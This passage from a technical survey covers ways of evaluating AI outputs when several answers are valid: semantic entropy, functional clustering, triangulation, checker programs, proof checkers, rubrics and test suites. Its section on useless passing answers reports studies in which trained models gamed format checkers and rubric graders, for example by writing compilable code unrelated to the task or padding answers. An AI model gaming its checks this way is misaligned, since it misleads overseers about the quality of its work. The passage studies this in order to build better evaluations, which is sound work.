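|---|---|---|
| One correct answer every time | 100% | 0 |
| Three correct answers, equally often | 100% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
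| One wrong answer every time | 0% | 0 |
| The four answers from the voting example | 60% | 1.33 |

A system that trusted low entropy would accept a repeated wrong answer and reject three different correct ones. When a question has only one correct answer, variation in meaning among samples is evidence of error, because if the samples split evenly among three meanings, at least two-thirds of them must be wrong. This inference fails when more than one of the meanings can be right.

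### Grouping programs by what they do

For code, we can group samples by running them and comparing their outputs. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) have a language model write many programs for the same task, along with a set of test inputs but no expected outputs. If the largest group with identical outputs contains at least a chosen share τ of the programs, the method returns a program from that group. Otherwise it abstains.

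Ravuri and Amarasinghe show that more test inputs and more programs make the groups more reliable. Two programs that differ on a fraction δ of inputs still end up in the same group with probability (1 − δ)^m after m random tests, so 300 tests would miss a 1% difference about 5% of the time. The probability that a group reaches τ by luck, when its true share is lower, falls exponentially with the number of programs. Both results are about agreement between programs and don't establish that the agreed output is correct. They also assume that each input has one correct output and treat tasks with several correct answers as out of scope.

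They tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, with programs written by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. About 65% of the models' unfiltered answers were wrong. With τ tuned to keep the error rate at 2%, the method answered 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6% without errors.

These results leave out seven of the 219 tasks because they had several valid outputs. Including them lowers the share answered at the 2% level to 31.1%, or 68 tasks instead of 78. The largest groups in those seven tasks counted as wrong, so staying at the 2% level required a higher threshold for every task. According to Dai and colleagues, LiveCodeBench is supposed to exclude such tasks.

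*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the entropy formula but groups programs without running them. A language model judges whether two programs would give the same output on every valid input. This is useful when an evaluator has no safe place to run the code or no access to the database it needs, though Bouchard and colleagues still prefer execution where it is reliable.

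They tested the method with five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a language for querying databases. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Functional entropy reached 0.83–0.86 on Python, 0.63–0.70 on Java and 0.67–0.84 on SQL. Either it or one of two related scores based on the same judgements ranked first in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Ordinary semantic entropy was mostly close to 0.5, because the entailment classifier put nearly all the programs in one group.

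Bouchard and colleagues found that the judge rarely grouped programs that behaved differently, but it wrongly separated about 10–18% of Python programs from others that behaved the same way. These wrong separations raise the entropy and make the model look less sure than it is. Tasks with several correct answers would have the same effect even with a perfect judge, because correct programs that behave differently belong in different groups.

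### Semantic triangulation

Dai and colleagues designed semantic triangulation to pick out correct programs even when they are rare or differ from one another. Their main example is the contest problem with question marks from the first section. The program receives a string s and a target t. It must replace each "?" in s with a lowercase letter so that the letters of t appear in the result in order, with gaps allowed, or report that this is impossible. For "a?a" and "ab", it should return "aba".

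GPT-4o wrote a correct program in only 7% of its attempts. Its most common incorrect program made up 23% of attempts, so a vote would choose it over the correct one. The incorrect program fails to track its position in the target and wrongly reports that "ab??e" cannot be made to contain "abcde".

Alternatively, the model can write a postcondition, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output meets the task's requirements. A correct postcondition would be an admissibility function for the program's outputs. But in 73% of its attempts, GPT-4o wrote a postcondition that didn't fully check reports of impossibility, so that postcondition accepted both the correct program and the common error.

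On LiveCodeBench, 15% of the generated postconditions that passed at least one program failed to tell a correct program from an incorrect one, and 36% of these failures led the method to select a wrong program. A postcondition can also repeat the program's mistake. One task required at least as many black balls as white balls, but both the program and its postcondition assumed equal numbers.

Triangulation has the model solve two related tasks as well as the original:

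- An enumerator lists every valid output for an input. For "??" and "a", it should return "aa", "ab" and so on.
- A partial inverse works backwards from an output to the possible targets. For "??" and the output "ab", it should return "a", "b" and "ab".

The model writes several candidates for each task, and the tool looks for an enumerator and an inverse that agree, meaning that the enumerator lists an output for a target exactly when the inverse lists that target for the output.

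A smaller task shows why both directions matter. Suppose a program must take a whole number i and return either i + 1 or i + 2, and a faulty enumerator lists only i + 1. Everything it lists is valid, so checking each item with a correct inverse finds no error. Starting from the output 2, however, the inverse returns 0 and 1 as possible inputs, and the fault shows up because the enumerator's list for 0 doesn't contain 2.

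Once the tool has found a matching pair, it accepts a program for the original task if the enumerator lists its output on every test input, so two programs that make different valid choices can both pass. The inverse is necessary because without it, an enumerator that lists too many outputs would let wrong programs through, as a permissive postcondition does. Dai and colleagues argue that matching mistakes are unlikely because the two tasks need different algorithms. They have computer-checked proofs that the two-way comparison pairs each distinct behaviour of one program with exactly one behaviour of the other, but how often a model makes matching mistakes has to be measured.

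Tests of the method used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 30 samples per task. On 175 LiveCodeBench tasks, programs that passed triangulation were 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than programs that satisfied a generated postcondition. When the tool could also abstain, its selections were correct about 7 percentage points more often than selections made by voting with a 50% minimum.

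For many-answer tasks, Dai and colleagues used the 31 CodeElo problems they had found and wrote a checker for each by hand. Triangulation's selections were correct 30 percentage points more often than plain voting's and 24 points more often than those based on postconditions. But plain voting never abstains, so part of its deficit comes from tasks where none of the samples was correct. Voting with a 50% minimum is a fairer comparison. Triangulation beat it by 10 points on average, but with only 31 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

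In about two-thirds of its failures, triangulation abstained even though a correct program was available, usually because the model couldn't solve the related tasks. The method is also poorly suited to some problems. For example, when a function returns only yes or no, too many inputs may give the same answer for an inverse to list them all.

### When the samples agree anyway

Even when a task has several correct answers, a model can give one of them much more often than the others. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) asked four models to solve logic puzzles 32 times each, using puzzles for which every solution was known. On the puzzles with six solutions, each model's most frequent solution made up 58–72% of its valid answers. If the models had chosen uniformly, that share would have been only about 26%. Different models often gave the same solution most frequently. Pairs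 of the three main models did so on 63–81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% by chance.

The models could still find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution, the models produced it 95–100% of the time on average, even if they rarely gave it without the clues. Telling the models to choose at random hardly changed the spread of their answers. Shuffling and relabelling the parts of the puzzle worked much better and usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

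This concentration helps majority voting, because correct samples no longer split the vote. But it makes a single reference less fair, since a model's score then depends mainly on whether the task's author stored the answer the model gives most often. An evaluator also can't conclude that a task has only one correct answer just because a model keeps giving the same one.

The same tendency is more harmful when a description is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a task from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The task asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests expected the largest whole number. Semantic entropy would be zero here, although the model fails the tests every time.

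Richter and Papadakis sampled 10 programs per task from each of three models and counted the tasks where all 10 behaved alike and were wrong. This happened on 10–16% of the original MBPP tasks, and on 23–55% when the descriptions were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was already 18–32% with the original descriptions, and making them less clear hardly changed it, so these failures probably come more from hard problems than from unclear wording.

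"Wrong" in these counts means the program failed the benchmark's tests. In the mixed-list example, the description allows the model's reading, so an evaluator who judges by the wording alone would call the failure a false reject.

More sampling can reveal other readings, but it is expensive. If a model gives a second reading with probability 1%, the chance that k samples all miss it is 0.99^k, which takes about 300 samples to fall below 5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many samples per task would cost over $391 for one run of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for 10 samples per task.

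Saparina and Lapata handle ambiguity differently. Their model lists up to five plausible readings of a request, with an answer to each. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which gives the model's outputs a numerical reward. On ambiguous questions, the reward is the fraction of the known answers that the model covers, so covering two out of three earns 2/3. On clear questions, it is the fraction of the model's answers that are right, so one right answer and one unnecessary extra earn 1/2. Without this second rule, the model could increase its reward by listing several answers to every question.

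Saparina and Lapata report that the model covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with, on both conversational questions and database queries. The training needs no written explanations of the different readings, but it needs examples with several recorded answers, so it depends on how complete those records are.

### What the remedies cost

Adding references is the simplest remedy. If four answers are equally likely, storing two of them raises a perfect model's expected score from 25% to 50%, and storing all four raises it to 100%. Storing every answer is practical only when the set is small. For "??" and the target "a", there are 51 valid strings, but for "????" there are 66,351. Collecting answers automatically can also let in wrong ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* considered accepting any output that a human solution had produced, but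 this significantly increased false accepts while reducing false rejects.

A program can do the listing instead, as in triangulation, but the extra programs take time and computation. With GPT-4o, the method that pairs an enumerator with an inverse took an average of 183 seconds and 39,630 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 24 seconds and 8,835 tokens for voting. The enumerator can also be wrong, and it can return only part of a very large or infinite set. When the list is partial, the tool treats an output that isn't on it as inconclusive.

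Rewriting the task can leave it with only one correct answer. "Return the smallest positive element" is an easy change, but other rewrites make a problem harder. Suppose we ask for the alphabetically first valid string in the question-mark problem. For "??" and the target "b", a simple program that places each needed letter as early as possible might return "ba". That was correct in the original task but is wrong in the new one, where the answer is "ab". The benchmark then tests a different skill, finding the first solution rather than any solution.

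Rewriting a task description makes more sense when the original was ambiguous. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous descriptions. In one task, the program had to delete "repeating" connections from a network. The description included an example that removed every copy of a repeated connection, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy. SpecFix added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and the model then solved the task.

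SpecFix edited about 24% of the task descriptions in two benchmarks. The models' success rate rose by about a third on those tasks and by 4.3 percentage points over all tasks. The tool relies on examples in the description to work out what the author meant. Without them, it can only make the model's most common reading more likely, which would not help if that reading is wrong.

The simplest remedy is to drop tasks with several correct answers. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) did this for TestCase-Eval, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* They excluded every Codeforces problem that needs a special judge, because evaluation is often unreliable when several outputs are valid. They also required ten correct human solutions to give identical outputs on the same inputs, which should catch most of the remaining many-answer problems. A further filter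 left 500 problems. Comparing outputs is much safer on such a set, but the benchmark can't measure how well models handle the roughly one quarter of contest problems that allow several answers.

An evaluator who can state what makes an output valid may not need any of these remedies. Dai and colleagues' hand-written checkers for the 31 CodeElo problems accept any valid output without needing a list of valid outputs.

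## Checks that need no reference answer

### Checker programs

A checker program reads a task's input and a proposed output, and tests whether the output meets the task's conditions. Suppose the task is to choose numbers from the list [3, 5, 2, 7] that add up to 10, using each number at most once, or to output -1 if no choice works. Both {3, 7} and {3, 5, 2} are correct, and this checker accepts either:

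```
check(numbers, target, output, possible):
    if output is -1:
        return 0 if possible, otherwise 1
    for each value v in output:
        if v occurs more often in output than in numbers:
            return 0
    return 1 if output adds up to target, otherwise 0
```

The loop verifies membership and has to count occurrences. A test that only looked up each value in the list would accept {5, 5}, which adds up to 10 but uses 5 twice when the list contains it only once.

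A reply of -1 is harder to check because it means that no subset works, and nothing in the output shows whether that is true. The checker therefore needs the extra argument "possible", which comes from a trusted solution. For four numbers, the trusted solution can try all 16 subsets. For 40 numbers there are about a trillion subsets, although adding up one proposed subset is still quick.

The alternative to a trusted solution is a certificate, an extra piece of output that proves the claim and is easy to verify. For the list [4, 6, 8] and the target 9, a program could output -1 and the number 2. The checker then confirms that 2 divides every number in the list but not 9, so no subset can sum to 9. This method fails for [3, 5, 2, 7] and the target 11, where -1 is also correct but the numbers have no common divisor above 1. Most theorists doubt that every impossible case of this problem has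 a short certificate.

Optimisation tasks raise the same difficulty. If the task is to find the smallest subset that adds up to 10, {3, 5, 2} has the right sum but is too large. The checker can count the elements, but it also needs the minimum size, which is two in this case. It can store this number without storing a particular subset, so it would accept every two-element subset that adds up to 10.

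*CodeContests+* includes the full code of a checker for an optimisation task. Given a garden divided into a grid of squares, each with some flowers, a program must output a path that connects up to seven marked squares and destroys as few flowers as possible. The checker adds up the flowers under the path and compares the total with the one the program reported and with a stored minimum. It then tests whether the path covers and connects all the marked squares.

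If the total is below the stored minimum, the checker reports that the stored answer must be wrong. But it compares the totals before it tests the path, so a program that lays no concrete and outputs a total of zero also triggers this report. That program's answer is invalid, and the checker should have tested validity first.

A postcondition does the same job as a checker program. Both can run on inputs for which nobody has worked out the correct output, so an evaluator can test a program on thousands of random inputs. Both accept wrong outputs if their author leaves out a condition, as GPT-4o often did in the question-mark problem.

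### Checkers written by language models

Contest sites usually keep their tests private, so researchers have language models write new tests and checkers. *CodeContests+* covers 11,690 problems and divides the work among three agents:

- The generator agent writes a program that produces test inputs.
- The validator agent writes a program that rejects inputs that break the problem's rules.
- The checker agent picks a ready-made checker, such as one that compares decimals within a tolerance, or writes a custom one if the problem allows several answers.

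The validator screens out illegal inputs, which could crash a correct program and cause it to be wrongly rejected. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million test inputs in CodeContests, the older dataset on which the new one builds, passed the validators.

The system also tests each checker on the sample output in the problem description, and the agent must revise any checker that rejects it. This catches some false rejects, but a checker that accepted everything would pass. The remaining errors were mostly false rejects on problems with many valid answers, where checkers are harder to write.

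To measure accuracy, the researchers ran 1.72 million real submissions with known verdicts on 10,166 problems. The true-positive rate is the share of correct programs that pass, and the true-negative rate is the share of incorrect programs that fail. Subtracting each from 1 gives the false-reject and false-accept rates, respectively. On more than 4,000 problems, the old dataset had a true-positive rate of 0.1 or less, so it rejected at least 90% of correct programs, mainly because of illegal inputs and missing checkers. The largest version of the new dataset has almost twice as many problems with high true-positive and true-negative rates. These rates measure the tests and checkers together, so they don't measure the checkers' accuracy separately.

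*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated checkers separately. A language model wrote a checker for each of 700 problems that need a special judge, and a model then reviewed and repaired the code. A checker counted as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. The first stage produced 334 valid checkers, and the repairs raised this to 426, leaving 39% of the problems without one. The repairs mostly made the validity tests stricter and the error tolerances more reasonable.

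An evaluator can write several checkers and keep the best one instead of repairing a single checker. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes three candidate checkers and 40 cases to test them on. Each case has an input, an output that may contain a mistake, a reference output and the expected verdict. The checkers can also read the reference output, so they are not fully independent of a stored answer. A model that misunderstands the problem could make the same mistake in a checker and in the cases that test it.

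The complete system, including its test inputs, agreed with the official verdict on 91.1% of human submissions to 7,538 problems. It rejected 14.1% of the correct programs and accepted 3.7% of the incorrect ones. On model-written submissions to 720 recent problems, it agreed 98.7% of the time. Removing the step that chooses among candidate checkers raised the false-reject rate on these recent problems only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

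*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests each checker for false accepts and false rejects. A model writes a wrong output that resembles a valid one to see whether the checker accepts it, and an unusual but correct output to see whether the checker rejects it. Because the model can be wrong about which outputs are correct, it is limited to small inputs and must show its reasoning, which a second model reviews.

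One fault was in a checker for a problem about splitting a phone number into hyphen-separated groups of two or three digits. The checker deletes spaces before examining the output and ignores a hyphen at the end. For the number 1234, it would therefore accept "12 - 34-", although the problem allows no spaces and the last hyphen separates nothing.

On 1,000 many-answer problems from *CodeContests+*, repairing the checkers raised the true-positive rate from 95.50% to 96.62% and the true-negative rate from 82.08% to 84.04%. Adding test inputs designed to break particular wrong programs then raised the true-negative rate to 96.05%. Many more wrong programs had therefore passed because of weak tests than because of faulty checkers.

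Zhou and colleagues found that *CodeContests+* rejected 31.6% of correct programs, while Shi and colleagues found that it rejected under 5%. The two studies used different samples of problems, and Shi and colleagues tested only C++ programs and copied the official compiler settings. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. An error rate measured in one setup may not hold in another, even when the tests and checkers are the same.

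Some checkers are also hard for anyone to write. *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, instructs a model to write a checker without any reference answer because verifying a solution is "far easier than computing it". That is true when the checker has to verify a proposed subset, but not when it has to verify a reply of -1. Another example, from Shi and colleagues, is deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, which is itself a difficult problem. In their work, human experts had to write or repair the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for very hard problems.

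### Proof checkers

In mathematics, the most reliable certificate is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a user writes a precise statement and its proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel accepts any valid proof, so the evaluator doesn't need a reference proof.

One way to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even is to write the numbers as 2k and 2m, which makes their sum 2(k + m). Another proof uses remainders. Both numbers leave remainder 0 when divided by 2, so their sum does too. The proofs share little text, but Lean would accept a formal version of either. It could also accept a proof that no subset of [3, 5, 2, 7] adds up to 11, which might go through all 16 subsets.

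False accepts are very unlikely if the evaluator runs Lean carefully. The evaluator must keep the theorem statement fixed so that a model can't replace it with an easier one. The evaluator must also reject unapproved axioms and the command "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning. There is still a small risk of a bug in Lean's kernel. Whether the formal statement matches what its author meant is a separate question.

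False rejects are more common. Lean can't check a correct proof written in ordinary English, and a valid formal proof may fail because checking runs out of time or the proof depends on a different version of a library. We also can't infer from a rejected proof whether the statement is true.

### Constraints on text

Programs can also test some properties of ordinary text. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. A short program checks each constraint, so IFEval needs no reference answers. *LIFT* (2026) describes IFEval as the first benchmark to make instruction following measurable.

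Leading models now score almost perfectly on IFEval, so researchers have built harder versions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. *LIFT* adds constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of an answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, spread the constraints over a conversation of four to ten user turns. The model's final response r has to satisfy all of them. If v₁, …, vₖ are the individual checks, each returning 1 or 0, the result is

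pass(x, r) = v₁(x, r) × v₂(x, r) × … × vₖ(x, r),

so a single failure makes the product zero. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks, and the average was 25.1%. When a task had three constraints, most models passed only about a third as often as when it had one.

Combining constraints can leave no acceptable answer. For example, no response can consist only of "a", "b", "c" or "d" and contain at least 50 words. Xu and colleagues never combine constraints of this kind with others, and they keep a task only if a strong model satisfies every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. This guarantees that some response passes, but it removes solvable tasks that were too hard for that model.

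### Checking claims one by one

Word counts and keyword checks don't measure whether an answer is true. To check a long factual answer without a reference answer, an evaluator can have a model split the text into separate claims and compare each with a trusted source. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, stands in Paris and is 500 metres tall" contains three claims, two of them correct, so it scores 2/3.

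Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors if a claim loses its context. A checker can't verify "It opened in 1889" without knowing what "it" refers to. The checker's errors also accumulate if the evaluator requires every claim to be correct. If a checker is right about each claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all 20 claims in an answer correctly only 36% of the time.

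The fraction of correct claims has two further weaknesses. Adding easy facts raises the score, since one false claim among 20 still gives 95%, and an answer can score well while leaving out nearly everything the user asked for. The grading scale in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the padding by counting errors instead. An answer gets 7 if it has no detectable factual errors, 5 if it has one or two minor errors, and 1 if it has five or more false claims. Separate scores measure how much of the required content the answer covers and whether all of its parts were necessary.

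### Rubrics and how to combine their items

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, which a person or a model marks as met or not met. Experts often write the criteria. In HealthBench (2025), for example, physicians wrote criteria for medical conversations, and a language model grades the responses. A rubric can include penalties. *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, subtracts penalty points from the points earned, divides the result by the maximum possible score and multiplies by 100.

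An evaluator can either require an answer to pass every rubric item or add up weighted points for the items it passes. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates the danger of equal weights with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the rubric has three items: the answer names Paris, has a heading, and ends with a friendly closing. The table shows the scores of three answers under four rules.

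| Answer | Every item must pass | Equal weights | Weights 8, 1, 1 | Zero without Paris, otherwise equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" alone | fail | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| "Lyon" with heading and closing | fail | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Paris" with heading and closing | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the wrong answer scores twice as high as the plain correct one. Requiring every item prevents this but rejects a correct answer for lacking a heading. The other two rules rank all three answers sensibly.

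*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this danger as the share of the score an answer can keep when it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. In the table, an answer that gets only the capital wrong keeps 0.67 under equal weights and 0.2 under the weights 8, 1 and 1. If the evaluator accepts every answer that scores at least t, an answer must pass any item whose share of the total weight is greater than 1 − t. Ten equally weighted items have a share of 0.1 each, so the weighted sum requires an answer to pass all ten only if t is above 0.9.

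That rule is also sensitive to grading errors. If a grader has an independent 3% chance of wrongly failing each item that an answer meets, a perfect answer fails a 10-item rubric 26% of the time and a 20-item rubric 46% of the time. With a weighted sum, the same answer would lose only 3% of the points on average in both cases.

*DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional projects for AI agents, combines the two approaches. Most criteria for the final delivery have weights between 1 and 10, or between −1 and −10 for faults. "Fatal gate" criteria, which cover essential requirements, carry no points, and a separate step checks them. The weights therefore have to represent only matters of degree.

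Better weights may not improve a rubric much overall. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Neither weighting the criteria nor grouping them in a hierarchy brought consistent improvements. This is compatible with the Paris example, because a few answers that fail something essential can have little effect on an average over many tasks. But it suggests that rubric authors should spend more effort choosing criteria than adjusting weights.

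### How reliably models apply rubrics

The strongest models can apply some rubrics about as consistently as experts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 judgements of whether a report met a criterion. The average κ was 0.694 between a model and an analyst and 0.622 between two analysts.

Other results are less favourable. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between models and people on yes-or-no items had a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76, at least 12 percentage points below the best human agreement. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so good results on the more common verdict can't hide errors on the rarer one. HealthBench's macro-F1 is 0.709.

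Allowing a third verdict for partial credit lowered agreement in *ResearchRubrics* by about 20 points. The paper concludes that partial credit makes grading ambiguous, but some of the drop comes from how agreement is measured. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three.

Graders also differ in whether they err toward strictness or leniency. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that models graded more strictly than human experts. The models agreed with 89–98% of the experts' "not met" judgments, but with a smaller share of their "met" judgments.

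Weaker graders can be far too lenient. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several models' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical questions, 4.4% of GPT-5's verdicts were false accepts and 3.0% were false rejects. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 37.1% were false accepts. These figures don't capture any mistakes that the three stronger models shared.

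Most of the false accepts that Mahmoud and colleagues examined happened because the grader read a criterion too loosely. In about a third of cases, it accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated or had not supported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point.

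Shorter criteria with one requirement each should reduce the first kind of error. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, attributes the substantial agreement among its judges partly to such criteria. When one model graded 510 items five times each, all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the items. This shows that the grader is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes every time.

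Rewriting a rubric can likewise make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without using human labels and found that models then agreed more with each other but no more with people. In *DEER* (2025), which evaluates long expert reports, splitting a rubric into many detailed items lowered the correlation between the graders' scores and expert ratings. The correlation was highest when the graders also had expert guidance on what to look for in each task.

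The choice of grader also affects published scores. Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same responses and found that switching graders changed a model's score by 5–9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models. A rubric score is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same grader than for estimating how many answers are acceptable.

### When an answer passes but is useless

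Suppose a user asks for an explanation of vaccines in 50 to 100 words that includes "antibody" and "immune". A program that checks only the length and the keywords would accept those two words repeated 30 times. The program would be working correctly, but length and keywords are only a small part of what the user wants.

Training a model against a format checker can push it towards answers that pass the check without doing the task. In *REFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, with format checkers supplying the reward. On a subtitle task, the share of outputs in the right format rose from 21.6% to 95.0%, while a separate quality score barely fell, from 47.3 to 46.4. On a chemistry task, the model had to turn a written laboratory procedure into code, and the checker tested only whether the code compiled. The pass rate rose from 13.3% to 52.6%,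 but in the example that Yao and colleagues examined, the trained model had written short, valid code unrelated to the procedure.

Rubrics cover more than format checkers do, but models can learn to exploit them too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions, with rewards from a rubric and a model grader. At regular intervals, they measured what fraction of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of a set of stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this fraction rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

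Even with the stronger grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, and the rubrics left out important faults. The judges without a rubric were also models with their own preferences, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison by human experts. Still, it suggests that an answer can actually meet more of the criteria and become worse.

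Rubric authors have responded by changing what their criteria assess. The instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warn against checklists of what an answer mentions and call for criteria about how its parts work together, such as whether a section advances the task or an intermediate step supports the result. For the vaccine question, "explains how antibodies help the body recognise a later infection" would be better than "mentions antibodies". But such criteria require more judgement, which gives graders more room to disagree.

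Another response is to add penalties for specific tricks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model examines several answers to the same prompt and looks for faults in the higher-scoring ones. Typical faults include padding, formulaic openings and closings, and a fixed template. The model turns each fault into a negative criterion. A list of penalties covers only the tricks already found, so the method repeats the search with new answers and the current list.

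## Test suites for self-contained programs

Most code benchmarks check a program with a test suite, which pairs a finite set of inputs with the outputs a correct program should produce. This works best for self-contained programs, such as a single function or a contest solution, because they run without the rest of a software project.

The evaluator first puts the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage the computer or reach the network. Chen and colleagues built one for HumanEval because generated code can contain harmful commands. The evaluator then feeds in each test input, compares the output with the expected one and stops any run that takes too long. If the inputs are i₁, …, iₘ and the expected outputs are o₁, …, oₘ, the check on a program p is

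C(x, p) = 1 if p(iⱼ) = oⱼ for every j, within the time limit, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for centuries not divisible by 400. If the tests are 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2025 (no), a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 will pass. So will a program that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year. The suite accepts every program that gives those three answers, and most of these programs are wrong for other years.

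### From text overlap to pass@k

Test suites replaced text-overlap scores such as BLEU, which can rate a wrong program above a correct one. For example, the wrong program `return [x - 1 for x in items]` differs from the reference `return [x + 1 for x in items]` by only one symbol. Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen HumanEval problems and found that the two distributions overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them cleanly.

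HumanEval instead reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes all the tests. The evaluator could sample exactly k programs per problem and see whether any pass, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues sampled n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and used the estimator

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

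averaged over all problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n (unlike the check C(x, p)), and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 2, there are 45 possible pairs. In 21 of them both programs fail, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.533.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.51 for the same numbers. It is too low on average because it allows both draws to pick the same failing program. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true probability.

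The best model in the HumanEval paper's headline results solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The 70.2% is achievable in practice only if someone can pick out the program that passes, which a user without the tests can't do. Taking more samples also makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests. The measure is still in use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 on HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark.

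### What a finite suite can miss

HumanEval has about eight tests per problem. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs would pass eight independent random tests with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Reducing this to below 5% would take 59 tests. Rarer errors are harder to find. The leap-year program that checks only for divisibility by 4 is wrong on 3 years in every 400, so it would pass eight random tests about 94% of the time.

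Real tests are not random, so they can be much better or much worse than this calculation suggests. Someone who knows the rule for centuries would test 1900 and expose the faulty program. But if the test author doesn't think of centuries, a hundred tests on ordinary years won't expose the fault. Inputs like 1900 are called edge cases, and other common ones are an empty list, a zero and the largest number the task allows.

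The same problem affects programs that generate test inputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that m tests are worth about m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results. If ρ is 0.1, 100 tests are worth about nine independent ones, and adding more can never make the suite worth more than ten. If each test also has a 5% chance of catching an error, the suite's detection rate levels off at about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The formula is an approximation, but when Ma and colleagues tried random inputs on contest problems, detection rates did level off below 100%.

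Coverage helps find such gaps by measuring how much of a program's code the tests run. Consider a correct solution to the leap-year task:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The tests 2023, 2024 and 2025 never reach `return True` or `return False` in the correct solution. A coverage report on that solution would show this, and the evaluator could add 2000 and 1900. A report on the faulty program would not reveal the gap, because that program has no code for centuries and a single test would run all of it.

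Tests can run a line without detecting a mistake in it. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes by making small changes to a correct program and counting how many of the altered copies, called mutants, fail the tests. Changing the 4 to a 2 in the last line of the solution produces a mutant that wrongly classifies 2022 as a leap year. The five tests so far cover every line but don't detect this mutant, so the evaluator should add a test for 2022.

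Some mutants can't be caught because they behave exactly like the original. For example, replacing `== 0` with `< 1` in the last line has no effect. No algorithm can identify every such mutant, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) notes, so a suite that misses some mutants isn't necessarily weak.

### EvalPlus

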